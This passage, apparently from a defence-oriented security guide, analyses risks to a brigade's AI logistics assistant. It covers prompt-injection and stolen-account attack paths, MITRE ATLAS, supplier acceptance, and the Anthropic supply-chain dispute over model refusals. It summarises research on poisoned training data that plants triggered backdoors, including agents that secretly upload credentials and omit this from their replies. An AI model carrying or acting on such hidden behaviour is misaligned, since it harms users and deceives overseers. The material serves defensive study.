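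The analysts first identify the *hazards* for each loss, which are system states that would lead to the loss in bad enough conditions. For the brigade, one hazard is an approved request that sends a convoy down a road it cannot use.

They then draw the *control structure*, which shows who directs what and what information comes back. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) says a controller can be a person, a team, a computer program or a language-model agent. Each controller has a *process model*, its picture of what it controls, and a *control algorithm*, its way of deciding what to do. The officer directs the supply company by approving requests. Much of her picture of the roads comes from the assistant's summary.

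Next, the analysts ask how each control action could be unsafe in the four ways STPA defines. A controller can fail to act when action is necessary, act when doing so causes harm, act at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop too soon or carry on too long. The officer could reject a convoy that a battalion urgently needs, approve one for the flooded road, or approve one after the tankers have left. The fourth way applies to actions that continue over time, such as a drone flight, which could end before the camera has seen the bridge.

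Finally, they look for the causes. The officer might approve the flooded road because the summary described the bridge as open. An enemy could have planted a false story, the model could have misread a true one, or the latest drone picture could date from before the flood. Only the first is an attack, but requiring a drone to look at the bridge before the convoy leaves would deal with all three. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the more general point that an AI model can operate exactly as its developers trained it and still lead to a hazard.

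STPA-Sec suits a brigade that is still deciding what to buy, because analysts can apply it to a design before any products exist. They can also use it on a system already in service. It is good at finding problems caused by missing information or a false picture of the situation, which explain many of the ways the assistant could cause a convoy to go wrong. It gives little help in judging how difficult an attack would be or which attacks enemies currently use. Its developers have reported that in safety work it found the scenarios that older methods did and others as well, but they had much less evidence for security when they proposed STPA-Sec.

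### Working forward from known attacks: ATT&CK and ATLAS

MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, maintains catalogues of how attackers behave. One of them, ATT&CK, covers computer networks and has separate parts for organisations' networks, mobile devices and industrial equipment. It sorts behaviour into *tactics*, an attacker's aims at each stage, such as getting in or stealing passwords, and *techniques*, the ways of achieving them. The October 2026 release lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 narrower variants for organisations' networks (MITRE's *Updates* (2026)).

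ATLAS does the same for AI. According to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, it reuses 14 of ATT&CK's tactics and adds two more, for gaining access to a model and for preparing an attack on one, for instance by training a stand-in model to practise on. The same page gives about 101 techniques and 57 case studies for the May 2026 release, compared with 66 and 33 in the September 2025 edition (MITRE's *Updates* (2025)), though the two counts may treat variants differently. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) explains that much of the growth concerns agents and language models, and that MITRE now issues updates every month. Several entries closely fit the brigade's assistant, including those on retrieval databases, agents' tools and prompt injection activated by a trigger.

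DoD's own advice about AI systems relies heavily on ATLAS. MITRE recommends applying ATT&CK by drawing a diagram of the data flows, identifying the components and flows whose failure would make the mission fail, and brainstorming what could go wrong with them. Analysts then look for catalogued techniques that an attacker could use against those parts. In the brigade, they would look up the service account in ATT&CK, which describes how intruders steal and use valid accounts and how defenders can detect this. For the web feed, they would consult the ATLAS entries on prompt injection.

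The result is still a list of techniques. Cunningham and Robbins (2026) point out in *Attack Flow* that such a list doesn't show what made each step possible or where a defender could have interrupted the sequence. Their tool, also called Attack Flow, draws an attack as connected actions, conditions and decision points. MITRE (2026) mapped the behaviour of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to ATLAS, drew the flow of an attack and worked out which techniques attackers depend on. Blocking one of those techniques blocks every path that needs it.

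Working forward suits an existing system, where the products are known and a security team has to decide what to monitor. It also gives a red team, a group that attacks the system with its owner's permission, a list of realistic attacks to choose from.

But a catalogue holds only what somebody has observed or published. ATLAS grades each technique by the evidence for it, and the lowest grade, "feasible", means that researchers have made the technique work in a laboratory. That grade is a poor reason to ignore a technique if the likely attacker is a foreign intelligence service, which does not publish its successes. Attackers also change. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 and mapped their activity to ATT&CK. From this sample, which contains only the accounts it caught, Anthropic concluded that the ability to orchestrate an operation now separates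 dangerous attackers from the rest, and that shared catalogues will have to change as quickly as attacks do.

A more ordinary problem is the number of combinations to check. Twelve components and 706 techniques and variants make 8,472, not counting the techniques in ATLAS. The brigade's engineers can avoid most of that work by first working backwards from possible losses. An afternoon with the operations and logistics officers would show which approvals, data flows and accounts lead to a loss, and the engineers could then check only those against the catalogues.

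### Two paths to the same loss

The assistant gives an enemy at least two ways to learn the brigade's fuel stocks. All the probabilities in this comparison are invented.

On one path, the attacker publishes a news story with an instruction hidden in its text. It gets through the inspection device and the feed's filters with probability 0.4. The model follows the instruction, and adds the brigade's stock figures to a drafted request for hired tankers, with probability 0.2. That is much higher than the 1% in the earlier example because this attacker has practised on a copy of the model. The officer approves the draft without noticing the extra figures, and the clerk forwards it to the haulage firm, whose email the attacker already reads, with probability 0.3. The chance that all three happen is

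0.4 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.024

On the other path, the attacker has bribed a contractor's technician who works on the secret network. The technician gets hold of the password to the assistant's service account with probability 0.05. The account opens the stock records from his own laptop with probability 0.9, and he takes the figures away before anyone notices with probability 0.8:

0.05 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.036

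The stolen account is 50% more likely than the other path, and it involves no attack on the AI. The hardest step is getting the password. After that, almost nothing stops the technician, because the account already has permission and the database receives queries from it all night.

Some public evidence suggests that real attackers also prefer ordinary methods. Bailey Bickley, who leads the NSA's work on protecting defence contractors, said in August 2025 that Chinese hackers' favourite way in was through publicly known flaws that nobody had patched, so they don't have to find new ones (Infosecurity Magazine's *#BHUSA*). Nicole Perlroth, a former cybersecurity reporter, said of Chinese intruders in the United States, "They don't hack in anymore; they log in" (Stanford's *National security experts discuss threat of cyberwarfare* (2025)). Both were describing systems that connect to the internet,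 whereas a secret network does not connect to it directly. Bickley's remark also depends on new flaws being hard to find, and AI has been making them easier to find.

The brigade can now compare changes. The last column assumes that the two paths succeed or fail independently.

| Change | Hostile report | Stolen account | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.024 | 0.036 | 0.059 |
| Remove the web feed | 0 | 0.036 | 0.036 |
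| Database accepts the account only from the assistant's server (0.9 becomes 0.1) | 0.024 | 0.004 | 0.028 |
| Account can read only the records its current task needs | 0.0024 | 0.004 | 0.006 |

Tying the account to one server lowers the total from 5.9% to 2.8%, and the officer would hardly notice the change. Removing the web feed, which somebody worried about AI would probably do first, lowers the total only to 3.6% and leaves the brigade without its news. Tying the account to one server also reverses the ranking of the paths, so the hostile report becomes the path to work on next.

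Limiting what the account can read helps with both paths. The original calculation for the hostile report assumed that the model could look up any figure the attacker wanted. If the records the task needs include those figures only one time in ten, the calculation needs an extra factor of 0.1. MITRE's *Defensive Posture* recommends looking for such convergence points, where several attack paths meet, when deciding where to concentrate defences.

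### How far to trust the numbers

The ranking is fragile because no security officer can tell a 3% chance from a 5% chance by judgement, and that difference is enough to change the order. If the technician's chance of getting the password is 0.03 instead of 0.05, the stolen account falls to 0.0216 and drops into second place.

The two figures may also measure different things. A bribed technician probably gets one try, while the owner of a news site can publish every day. If 0.024 is the chance for one story, two independent stories give the attacker

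1 − 0.976² ≈ 0.047

which is enough to overtake the stolen account. To compare paths fairly, analysts have to fix a period, such as a month, and estimate how often each attacker would try in that time.

Multiplying the probabilities is safe only if each one accounts for the earlier steps. An attacker who writes well enough to fool the model may also write well enough to fool the officer. In that case, 0.3 is too low for the drafts that reach her, even if it is right for bad drafts in general.

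The engineers can test the ranking by halving and doubling each guess and checking whether the order changes. Here it does, so they should treat the two paths as about equally likely. Limiting the account's reading rights reduces the risk from both paths, so they can choose that step without knowing which is more likely. Later, a red team can replace some of the guesses with measurements, although nobody can measure the chance that an enemy bribes a technician.

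### Stanton's warning about deferred maintenance

Every link on the map also depends on the condition of the equipment around it, which was the main subject of Stanton's speech. He also directs the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the Pentagon's network. He said the military understands what it means for a tank or a ship to be ready for use, but for three decades has not treated its networks and data as weapon systems. He said it had put off maintenance "to our potential peril", according to Lawrence's report, or "to our detriment", according to MeriTalk's *Stanton Calls for Weapon-System Mindset to Improve Cyber Readiness*. In both accounts, his remedy is to install patches and new versions of operating systems when they come out, and to make the people who run the networks requalify regularly, as soldiers do on a firing range.

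News coverage changed the meaning of a figure from the speech. According to Lawrence, Stanton said that the number of *zero-day* vulnerabilities, flaws that attackers can use before the maker has a fix, had grown tenfold. A week later, Raw Story's *Top cyber general warns of Pentagon 'peril' as tech vulnerability spikes* (2026) described a tenfold spike in vulnerabilities across the Pentagon's own networks. World Journal's *AI讓敵人更容易發動攻擊 國防部老舊網路出現國安風險*, a Chinese-language account of a Washington Post story, described a tenfold rise in the national security risk from those networks. The words Lawrence quotes support neither the Raw Story version nor the World Journal one. They also include no count, period or source, so the tenfold figure is not a sound input for a path calculation.

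The speech is better evidence for a change in method. A team that once dismissed an attack path because it required an unknown flaw in the inspection device should reconsider that path, since such flaws are now easier to find. An old, unpatched server that seemed too minor to fix might now complete an attack path. Whoever maps the system can also use deferred maintenance as a guide to where to look, because equipment that nobody has updated for years often has no current owner or documents.

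### How maps go wrong

Brett Goldstein, who led the Pentagon's Defense Digital Service until 2021, says weaknesses stayed hidden for so long partly because "there were too many systems and too few people who understood them" (The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Vet Who Predicted Outage Chaos Issues Darker Warning*). He was writing after a run of outages at Microsoft, at US banks and in air traffic communications. None appeared to come from an attack, but each showed how a small part could bring down a large system. He argues that AI can search for such parts faster than people can, and that defenders should use it to find them before attackers do.

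Maps of a system often omit forgotten accounts. Suppose that the contractor who installed the brigade's assistant created a test account with permission to read and change the stock records, and that it still works eight months later. No soldier uses it, so nobody would notice a stranger using it. The map shows only the service account, so the engineers would calculate the risk of a stolen password for that account and overlook the test account. They can find it by listing every account in the database itself, with its owner and the date of its last use. They should close any account without an owner.

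Undocumented links multiply as systems grow. Gadepally and colleagues note that most modern decision-support systems contain five or more specialised data stores, and that connecting N stores directly takes nearly N² links. Five stores need up to 20 one-way links, which different people may build years apart. Engineers can find many of the undocumented ones by recording a week of network traffic and comparing it with the system diagram. This won't reveal a clerk who retypes figures into an email, so they also have to ask people how they do their work. Components that two systems share, like the one behind OpenAI's July 2026 incident, are also easy to miss.

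An accurate map can go out of date when the system changes. DoD points out that AI systems may change while in operation, as organisations update training data, add models or change their technical approach. Its guide does not apply retroactively to systems that were already running, though organisations should use it in their annual reviews of security controls. The guide also recommends checking, at least whenever a system comes up for re-authorisation, whether the information it produces has become more sensitive. The assistant's summaries might well have become more sensitive. If the division adds the positions of neighbouring brigades to the database, the same summary will contain more secrets even though nobody has changed the assistant.

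Agents that manage the network could make a map of it outdated within seconds. Stanton said he could not accept the risk of an agent changing a configuration in ways he did not understand, because the change might cut off an infantryman's radio during a fight. He suggested using a *digital twin*, a software copy of the network, to forecast the effects of such changes. The copy would have the same gaps as the records engineers built it from, so a radio link missing from the map would probably be missing from the forecast.

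The brigade can limit the problem by putting a date and an owner's name on the map, and by redrawing the affected part whenever somebody adds or removes a model, a data source, an account or an outside recipient. When the haulage contract ends, someone also has to take the firm's address off the gateway's list, or the next request for hired tankers may still go to a company that no longer works for the army.

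## Accepting models, data and software from suppliers

The brigade's engineers can remove an address from the gateway's list or stop an account from reading the stock records. They have far less control over the language model, which a company trained on text written by strangers before the brigade considered buying it. *Acceptance* is the step at which a buyer examines a supplied part and decides whether to put it into the system. The buyer has the most bargaining power then, because the supplier still wants the contract.

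Suppose a contractor offers the brigade a better assistant. The contractor took an *open-weight* model, one whose maker publishes the weights for anyone to download, and *fine-tuned* it, or trained it further, on supply work. So far the brigade has seen only the new assistant's score on the contractor's logistics questions, which is 94%, against 81% for the present one.

### What to demand from the supplier

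The engineers should ask for the model's *provenance*, a verifiable record of where the data, model and code came from and who changed them. The record should show which published model the contractor started from, who wrote the fine-tuning examples and who could edit them. Congress in effect wrote a checklist in section 1513 of the defence policy act for fiscal year 2026, which counts the source code, the weights, the development methods and data, and the software for evaluating trustworthiness as parts of an AI system (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025, in AGORA's online collection of AI laws). The contractor can hand over its own examples but probably can't say what text the maker of the original model used. The engineers should record that gap instead of accepting a phrase like "publicly available data".

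They also need a *software bill of materials* (SBOM), a list of every software component in the product with its version. When somebody finds a flaw in a widely used component, the brigade can check in minutes whether the product contains it. Without the list, it has to ask the contractor, who may have to ask a subcontractor.

Test results are useful only if they come with the questions, the test conditions and the model's wrong answers. A score of 94% means little if the contractor wrote the questions and then trained the model on similar ones. The brigade can write 200 questions of its own and keep them from the contractor. A test of that size is enough to distinguish a model that scores 94% from one that scores 81%, but not from one that scores 92%.

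Finally, the contract should require the supplier to announce changes, because acceptance tests of one model are not evidence about its replacement. A clause that the General Services Administration (GSA), a central purchasing agency of the US government, issued in September 2026 can serve as a template. According to The Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), a contractor must give 30 days' written notice before a material change such as replacing the model, which leaves time to test the new one. If the maker withdraws the model, the contractor must pass on the news within five business days of the maker's notice. The contractor may itself depend on the maker for this information, according to the same article, so the brigade should ask to see what the maker has promised the contractor. Someone who downloads an open-weight model may have no such promise.

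### How poisoned training data leaves a hidden trigger

Provenance matters because someone can train a model to behave in ways that ordinary tests miss. A *backdoor* is behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular *trigger*, such as a phrase, a date or a file name.

If an attacker slips documents into the training data, and an odd phrase always comes before a certain behaviour in those documents, the model learns to link the two. The rest of the data teaches normal behaviour and almost never contains the phrase, so little of it contradicts the link. The finished model behaves normally until somebody uses the phrase.

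Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, often 0.1%, to poison a model. For a model trained on 260 billion *tokens* (fragments of text), that would mean roughly 155,000 documents of average length. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, with an amount of text suited to each size. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text at random points. They also trained the two smaller sizes with half and with double the text. They repeated every combination three times, which made 72 models.

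Each poisoned document began as ordinary text, continued with the trigger and ended in gibberish. The backdoor worked if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and coherent text otherwise. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although those 250 made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest. Seeing more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model did not protect the largest. In separate fine-tuning experiments, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference.

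One determined person could write 250 documents, but that number comes from this experiment and may not apply elsewhere. Producing gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach a model. The largest model was small by commercial standards, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives *post-training*, the later stage that turns a predictor of text into an assistant. A different backdoor, which made models switch from English to German, slowly weakened when they trained the models on more clean text.

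A year later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a backdoor survives later training. Two of the same researchers were on the team. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, and then trained each model on only clean data to act as an agent that runs commands. The trigger was a folder name that could occur naturally on the target's computers, and it was meant to make the agent issue a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program.

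Each poisoned agent had 32 tries at every triggered request, and a request counted as a success if the agent issued the command at least once. The success rate was 13% for the smallest model, 52% for the middle one and 93% for the largest. When the trigger was a rare string hidden in material the agent read, the largest model's rate was only about 10%. Without a trigger, the poisoned agents almost never issued the command, and the largest scored 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned counterpart. The most effective poison was ordinary prose that stated the rule as a fact, so a filter looking for suspicious sample dialogues would miss it.

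This attack needed far more poisoned documents than the gibberish attack. Hu and colleagues used about 500,000 at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. With 2,500, the rare-string version worked on 1.4% of requests, in a single run. The attack also succeeded more often on larger models, but nobody has shown that this trend continues up to the model sizes that armed forces buy.

Clean training sometimes removes backdoors. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, disabled a backdoor planted in an earlier fine-tuning stage. The same kind of training left Hu and colleagues' backdoor almost unchanged, at 91% compared with 92% before. The two teams planted different behaviours at different stages, so a supplier who claims that later training cleans the model needs to support that claim with evidence from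 its own process.

An attacker must also get the documents into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) identifies public comment sections as a route, since anyone can post there and web crawlers collect the pages. The paper also stresses that developers' filtering may remove poisoned texts before training, so the number posted can overstate how many reach the model.

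### What a buyer can check in a finished model

The brigade's contractor controls the fine-tuning data, so it doesn't need comment sections. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) studied almost exactly this case. The researchers fine-tuned open-weight models of 4 and 8 billion weights as agents that carry out software tasks. The agents worked properly until the system date reached 2026. After that, on at least 99.6% of requests, they did the requested work and also uploaded the user's credentials. At the standard setting, their replies never mentioned the upload. The larger model scored as well as the original on average across 18 benchmarks.

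The models needed no special training to leave the malicious action out of their replies. Each poisoned example was a clean conversation with one extra action inserted, so the reply after it described only the legitimate work, and the models copied that pattern. The brigade could therefore read every answer such an agent gave and find nothing wrong.

Several checks are available, and they need different access.

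| Check | What the buyer needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the file's fingerprint with the supplier's | The file and a signed fingerprint | Anything wrong before release |
| Ask the brigade's own questions | A running model | Any behaviour that needs a trigger |
| Read the fine-tuning examples | The supplier's real data | Examples the supplier withheld |
| Run the model with its randomness turned up | The weights and a way to spot bad actions | Backdoors that rarely leak |
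| Scan for triggers | The weights | Triggers that vary or depend on context |
| Compare with a clean twin | The original model and the training recipe | Poison already in the original |
| Inspect each action before it runs | Only the actions | False statements in text |

The *fingerprint* is a short code that software calculates from a file, and changing anything in the file changes the code. A match proves that the brigade received what the contractor released. If the contractor poisoned the model before releasing it, the fingerprints will still match.

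Reading a random sample of the training examples takes little effort and can be surprisingly effective at detecting poisoning. Across 161 runs, Pallakonda and colleagues found that no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and that backdoors became common at about 1,000. If 1,000 of 4,000 examples are poisoned, a random sample of 20 has a 1 − 0.75²⁰, or 99.7%, chance of including at least one. If 1,000 of 100,000 are poisoned, the chance is only 18%. The check also fails if the reader doesn't recognise a poisoned example, or if a dishonest contractor hands over a cleaned copy of the data.

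Raising the randomness of a model's outputs works as a check for poisoning because a poisoned model sometimes misbehaves without its trigger. With randomness set high, one of the SilentCall models did so on about 1.3% of ordinary requests. Further training by the attacker cut that to about 0.7%, so an attacker can make this check slower.

Scanners try to reconstruct a backdoor's unknown trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a Microsoft scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models that produced a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With a sample that small, a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still raise no false alarms about one time in 18. Another method, in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), produced phrases close to the trigger of a public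 test model, but none of them activated the backdoor. An engineer would learn which subject to worry about but would not have proof of a backdoor.

Testing every possible trigger is impractical. If the trigger could be any two words in order from a vocabulary of 10,000, there would be 100 million pairs to test, which would take over three years at one per second. Testing every three-word trigger would take 10,000 times as long.

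The brigade can still test likely triggers. It can run its 200 questions with the clock set to each of the next ten years, which takes an evening and would have exposed SilentCall. It should also try the names of its own units, folders and area of operations, because Hu and colleagues' most effective trigger was an ordinary name from the target's surroundings.

Both teams recommend monitoring an agent's actions regardless of the model's test results. Pallakonda and colleagues' monitor caught every malicious action, but all of those actions were the same upload. It also wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate actions, which would mean about seven false alarms a day if the assistant made 400 queries a day. The monitor would not detect a backdoor that makes the assistant describe a certain bridge as open.

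On this evidence, the brigade could reasonably let the new assistant draft text from records that a clerk selects, without giving it a database account. If the contractor shares its training recipe, the Army could train a clean version of the model once and compare it with the contractor's on behalf of every brigade, since a single brigade lacks the computers and staff to do this.

### Who hosts the model

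Where a model is hosted determines who can interfere with it after acceptance. A vendor can run the model on its own computers, a cloud company can run it in a region reserved for government, or the brigade can run it on the two servers in the command post.

| | Vendor's own service | Government cloud | Local servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change the model | The vendor, possibly without the buyer noticing | The vendor or cloud operator, under the department's rules | Whoever installs updates |
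| Who can see the data | The vendor's staff, as far as contract and controls allow | The operator's administrators and anyone helping them | The brigade's administrators and visiting technicians |
| Who can cut it off | The vendor, or anyone who breaks the link | The vendor, the operator, the department, or anyone who breaks the link | The department by order, or an enemy who destroys the servers |

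When a vendor runs the service itself, the brigade never holds the file, so it can't check the file's fingerprint or scan it. The brigade depends instead on the notice clause in the contract.

A government cloud limits who has access, but the buyer still has to check who those people are. In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department systems, including those at Impact Levels 4 and 5. Department rules barred foreigners from such access, so Microsoft used "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who typed in the commands that the engineers supplied. Many escorts lacked the skill to judge those commands, and one said, "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell".

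Microsoft replied that its global workers had no direct access to customer data or systems, that escorts received specific training, and that an internal review process checked requests. ProPublica did not establish that anyone had used the arrangement for an attack. Microsoft said soon after the report that it had stopped using China-based engineers for this work. The practice had run for nearly a decade, and John Sherman, the department's chief information officer under President Biden, said that he "probably should have known about this". Asking only who had access would not have revealed the arrangement, so buyers should also ask who writes the commands that people with access type.

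Local hosting gives the brigade the most control and the most work. The supplier can't alter the file remotely, but it still decides what an update contains. Poland chose a form of local hosting in November 2026, when it signed a five-year deal worth about $300 million for the Maven Smart System. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* reports the defence minister as saying that Poland would keep the servers, the data and "all the keys". The newsletter points out that this leaves open who writes and updates the software, and what Poland would do if it wanted to leave in year three.

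### The Anthropic designation

A supplier can also limit what the buyer does with the model, and the buyer's government can ban the supplier. Anthropic, for example, signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. It wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). After talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws on 3 March 2026, which let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it.

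The department based its case on concerns about reliability. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the department cited Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and a possible operation that Anthropic had said would breach its terms of use. It feared that people would die if the model refused to cooperate during active operations.

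Anthropic replied that the law requires malice, which nobody had found, and that the department had less drastic options. It also called the designation a punishment for its public statements on AI safety and said the department had denied it a fair procedure. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic had resolved the refusals and the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment.

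On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down the designation made under the law whose definition concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and barred the department from enforcing it. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that this act covers risks from "any person". The majority concluded that the act requires no hostile intent. It treated the department's failure to follow the required procedure beforehand as harmless, and found no link between the designation and Anthropic's advocacy. The dissenting judge read this act as also requiring malice.

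Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed three major rulings in the executive's favor since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The surviving designation remains binding unless a court rules otherwise. According to Mondaq, contractors must remove Anthropic products only when a contracting officer directs them to in writing. National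 Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) still advises them to treat the order as an active requirement.

The appeals court relied partly on the fact that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates. Training gives a supplier influence that local hosting can't remove, as the backdoor experiments show, but every supplier has that influence, so it isn't enough to identify a risky one. The department's worry about refusals is more specific, and a buyer can test for them. Before accepting a model, the brigade should try its own lawful requests on it, including ones about weapons, count the refusals, and read the terms of use.

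Changing supplier may not remove the limits. In July 2026 OpenAI said that its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions (Broadband Breakfast, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This is OpenAI's own description, and the contract wording may differ from what Anthropic sought.

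A brigade that had built its assistant on Claude would have had to stop using it on its own department's order, even if the assistant ran on the brigade's own servers. Replacing the model is easier if prompts, test questions and stock records are kept in formats that another model can use.

### The rules as they stand

Section 1513, which became law on 18 December 2025, requires the department to write a security framework for the AI it buys. The framework must cover insider threats, data poisoning, tampering, theft and monitoring, with the strictest protection for the most capable systems. The department must then bind contractors to it through its procurement rules. Congress also told the department to weigh these requirements against the harm of slowing AI development. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that the section sets a deadline of 16 June 2026 for a progress report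 but none for the framework itself. Until the rules exist, a buyer that wants these protections has to write them into its own contract.

Congress expected the framework to build on existing schemes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks how defence contractors protect sensitive information. Some contractors assess themselves, and others were due to need a certificate from an outside assessor. On 13 July 2026 the department paused the phase that would have expanded outside assessment from 10 November. MeriTalk reported that a memo of 3 September told contracting officers to remove the outside-assessment requirement from current solicitations and contracts. Contractors keep their basic security duties, but for now the brigade relies on its contractor's own statement that it meets them.

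A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September treats AI-generated code as unverified input and requires the same or similar review and testing as for code written by hand, according to MeriTalk. A person must approve AI-generated changes to functions that affect security or safety. Developers may not put the department's non-public information into outside AI tools, and software projects must record the models, versions and significant datasets used to generate or test code. If the contractor used a chatbot to write the program that strips formatting from news pages, that record should show it.

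The GSA clause took effect on 19 October 2026 for GSA purchases of language-model systems that handle government data. Besides the notice periods, it requires contractors to report incidents affecting that data within 72 hours, impose some of the duties on subcontractors, and delete the data and any custom model weights when the contract ends. Contractors may not train models for other customers on government data without permission. The clause doesn't cover the Pentagon's own purchasing, but the brigade's contracting officer can borrow its terms.

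### The case for and against certification

Outside certification appeals to a buyer like the brigade, which can't send inspectors to every supplier. One assessment can serve all of a contractor's customers, and the assessor, unlike the contractor, doesn't lose a sale if the result is bad. During the department's review of CMMC, third-party assessors asked how anyone would now demonstrate that contractors follow federal policies.

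The drawback is cost. The department cited estimates of $593,800 per certification for a small business that needs an outside assessor and about $388,600 for one that may assess itself. If the two figures are comparable, self-assessment still costs about two-thirds as much, so most of the expense would come from meeting and documenting the requirements. High costs also drive small firms out of defence work, and some of those firms are the only makers of certain parts.

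Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, raised a different objection: "Compliance doesn't equal security". She called compliance a check at one point in time, and added that CMMC did not address how to protect a manufacturing line. Her point about timing is right, but it applies equally to a self-assessment and is a reason to check more often. More than half of respondents to the review favoured a pause and some reform, though many of them presumably pay for the certificates.

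Such a certificate also covers only how the company handles information, not the model. Even the publisher in the SilentCall experiments could have run a secure network. For the brigade, a CMMC certificate would be fair evidence that outsiders had not tampered with the contractor's training examples or stolen the brigade's stock figures from the contractor's offices. It would not show what the contractor itself had put in the examples, so the brigade would still have to draw its 20 at random and read them.

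## Protecting the data that flows in and out of the model

Suppose the 20 examples are clean and the brigade installs the model. Even a sound model will write a false summary if it works from false reports, and an accurate summary does harm if the enemy reads it. So the engineers go back to their map and trace the data from the drone's camera to the email that reaches the haulage firm. At each point they ask what an enemy could change or read, which control would help, and how much that control would burden a busy headquarters.

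### What the drone reports

The contractor's drone model learned from labelled images which patterns of shape, shade and texture go with trucks, and it identifies trucks only by those patterns. In an evasion attack, an enemy can hide a real truck by breaking up its patterns, as the stickers in the Army Research Laboratory's work did, or build a decoy that has the same patterns. Neither method requires access to the brigade's network, because the misleading image enters through the drone's camera.

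The usual data protections, such as encrypting and signing the drone's message, do nothing about this, because a message about a decoy will still arrive intact. The confidence score doesn't help much either. It reflects how well an image fits what the model learned, so a carefully built decoy may score above 0.71 and a real truck under a muddy tarpaulin may score below it.

A second sensor that measures something different does help. Painted plywood, for instance, reflects radar much less than steel does. How much a radar adds depends on whether it fails for the same reasons as the camera. Suppose each of them reports a truck that isn't there at 5% of the places it checks. If the errors are independent, both are wrong at 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 of places, or 0.25%. Now suppose a fifth of each sensor's errors come from a cause they share. Both are then wrong together at 1% of places, and each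 has a further 4% chance of failing by itself. The chance that both are wrong is about

0.01 + 0.04² = 0.0116

or 1.16%, more than four times as high. A third sensor with the same weakness would only lower it to 0.01 + 0.04³, about 1.01%. If the brigade instead halves the shared part, to a tenth of the errors, the figure is 0.005 + 0.045², or about 0.70%. It gains more from making two sensors less alike than from buying a third.

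Some shared causes of error are easy to find once someone looks. A camera and a radar on the same drone take their position from the same satellite navigation receiver and send their results through the same small program that turns detections into text. If an enemy shifts the drone's apparent position by a kilometre, both sensors will place a truck at the same wrong bridge. The enemy also chooses where to cause errors, so the error rate testers measured on ordinary ground is a poor guide to the rate at a bridge where somebody has had a week to build decoys. Cross-checking the sensors still helps, because a decoy that fools both costs more to make than one that fools only one.

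Comparing the outputs of several AI models is a weaker version of the same idea. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with the FBI, the US civilian cyber agency CISA and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends using the consensus of several distinct models, so that poisoned training data in one doesn't determine the result. This helps less against a decoy, because every model receives the same picture.

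Requiring agreement also makes the brigade miss things. Suppose that each sensor, independently, overlooks 10% of real trucks:

| Rule | Reports a truck that isn't there | Misses a real truck |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 5% | 10% |
| Camera and radar must agree | 1.2% | 19% |
| Either one is enough | 8.8% | 1% |

A detection by either sensor is enough to warn a convoy, but the brigade would want both sensors to detect the truck before anyone fires on it. The assistant can support that choice only if the line of text it receives lists each sensor's result separately ("camera yes, radar no"). At present, the line contains a single score.

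### What the battalions report

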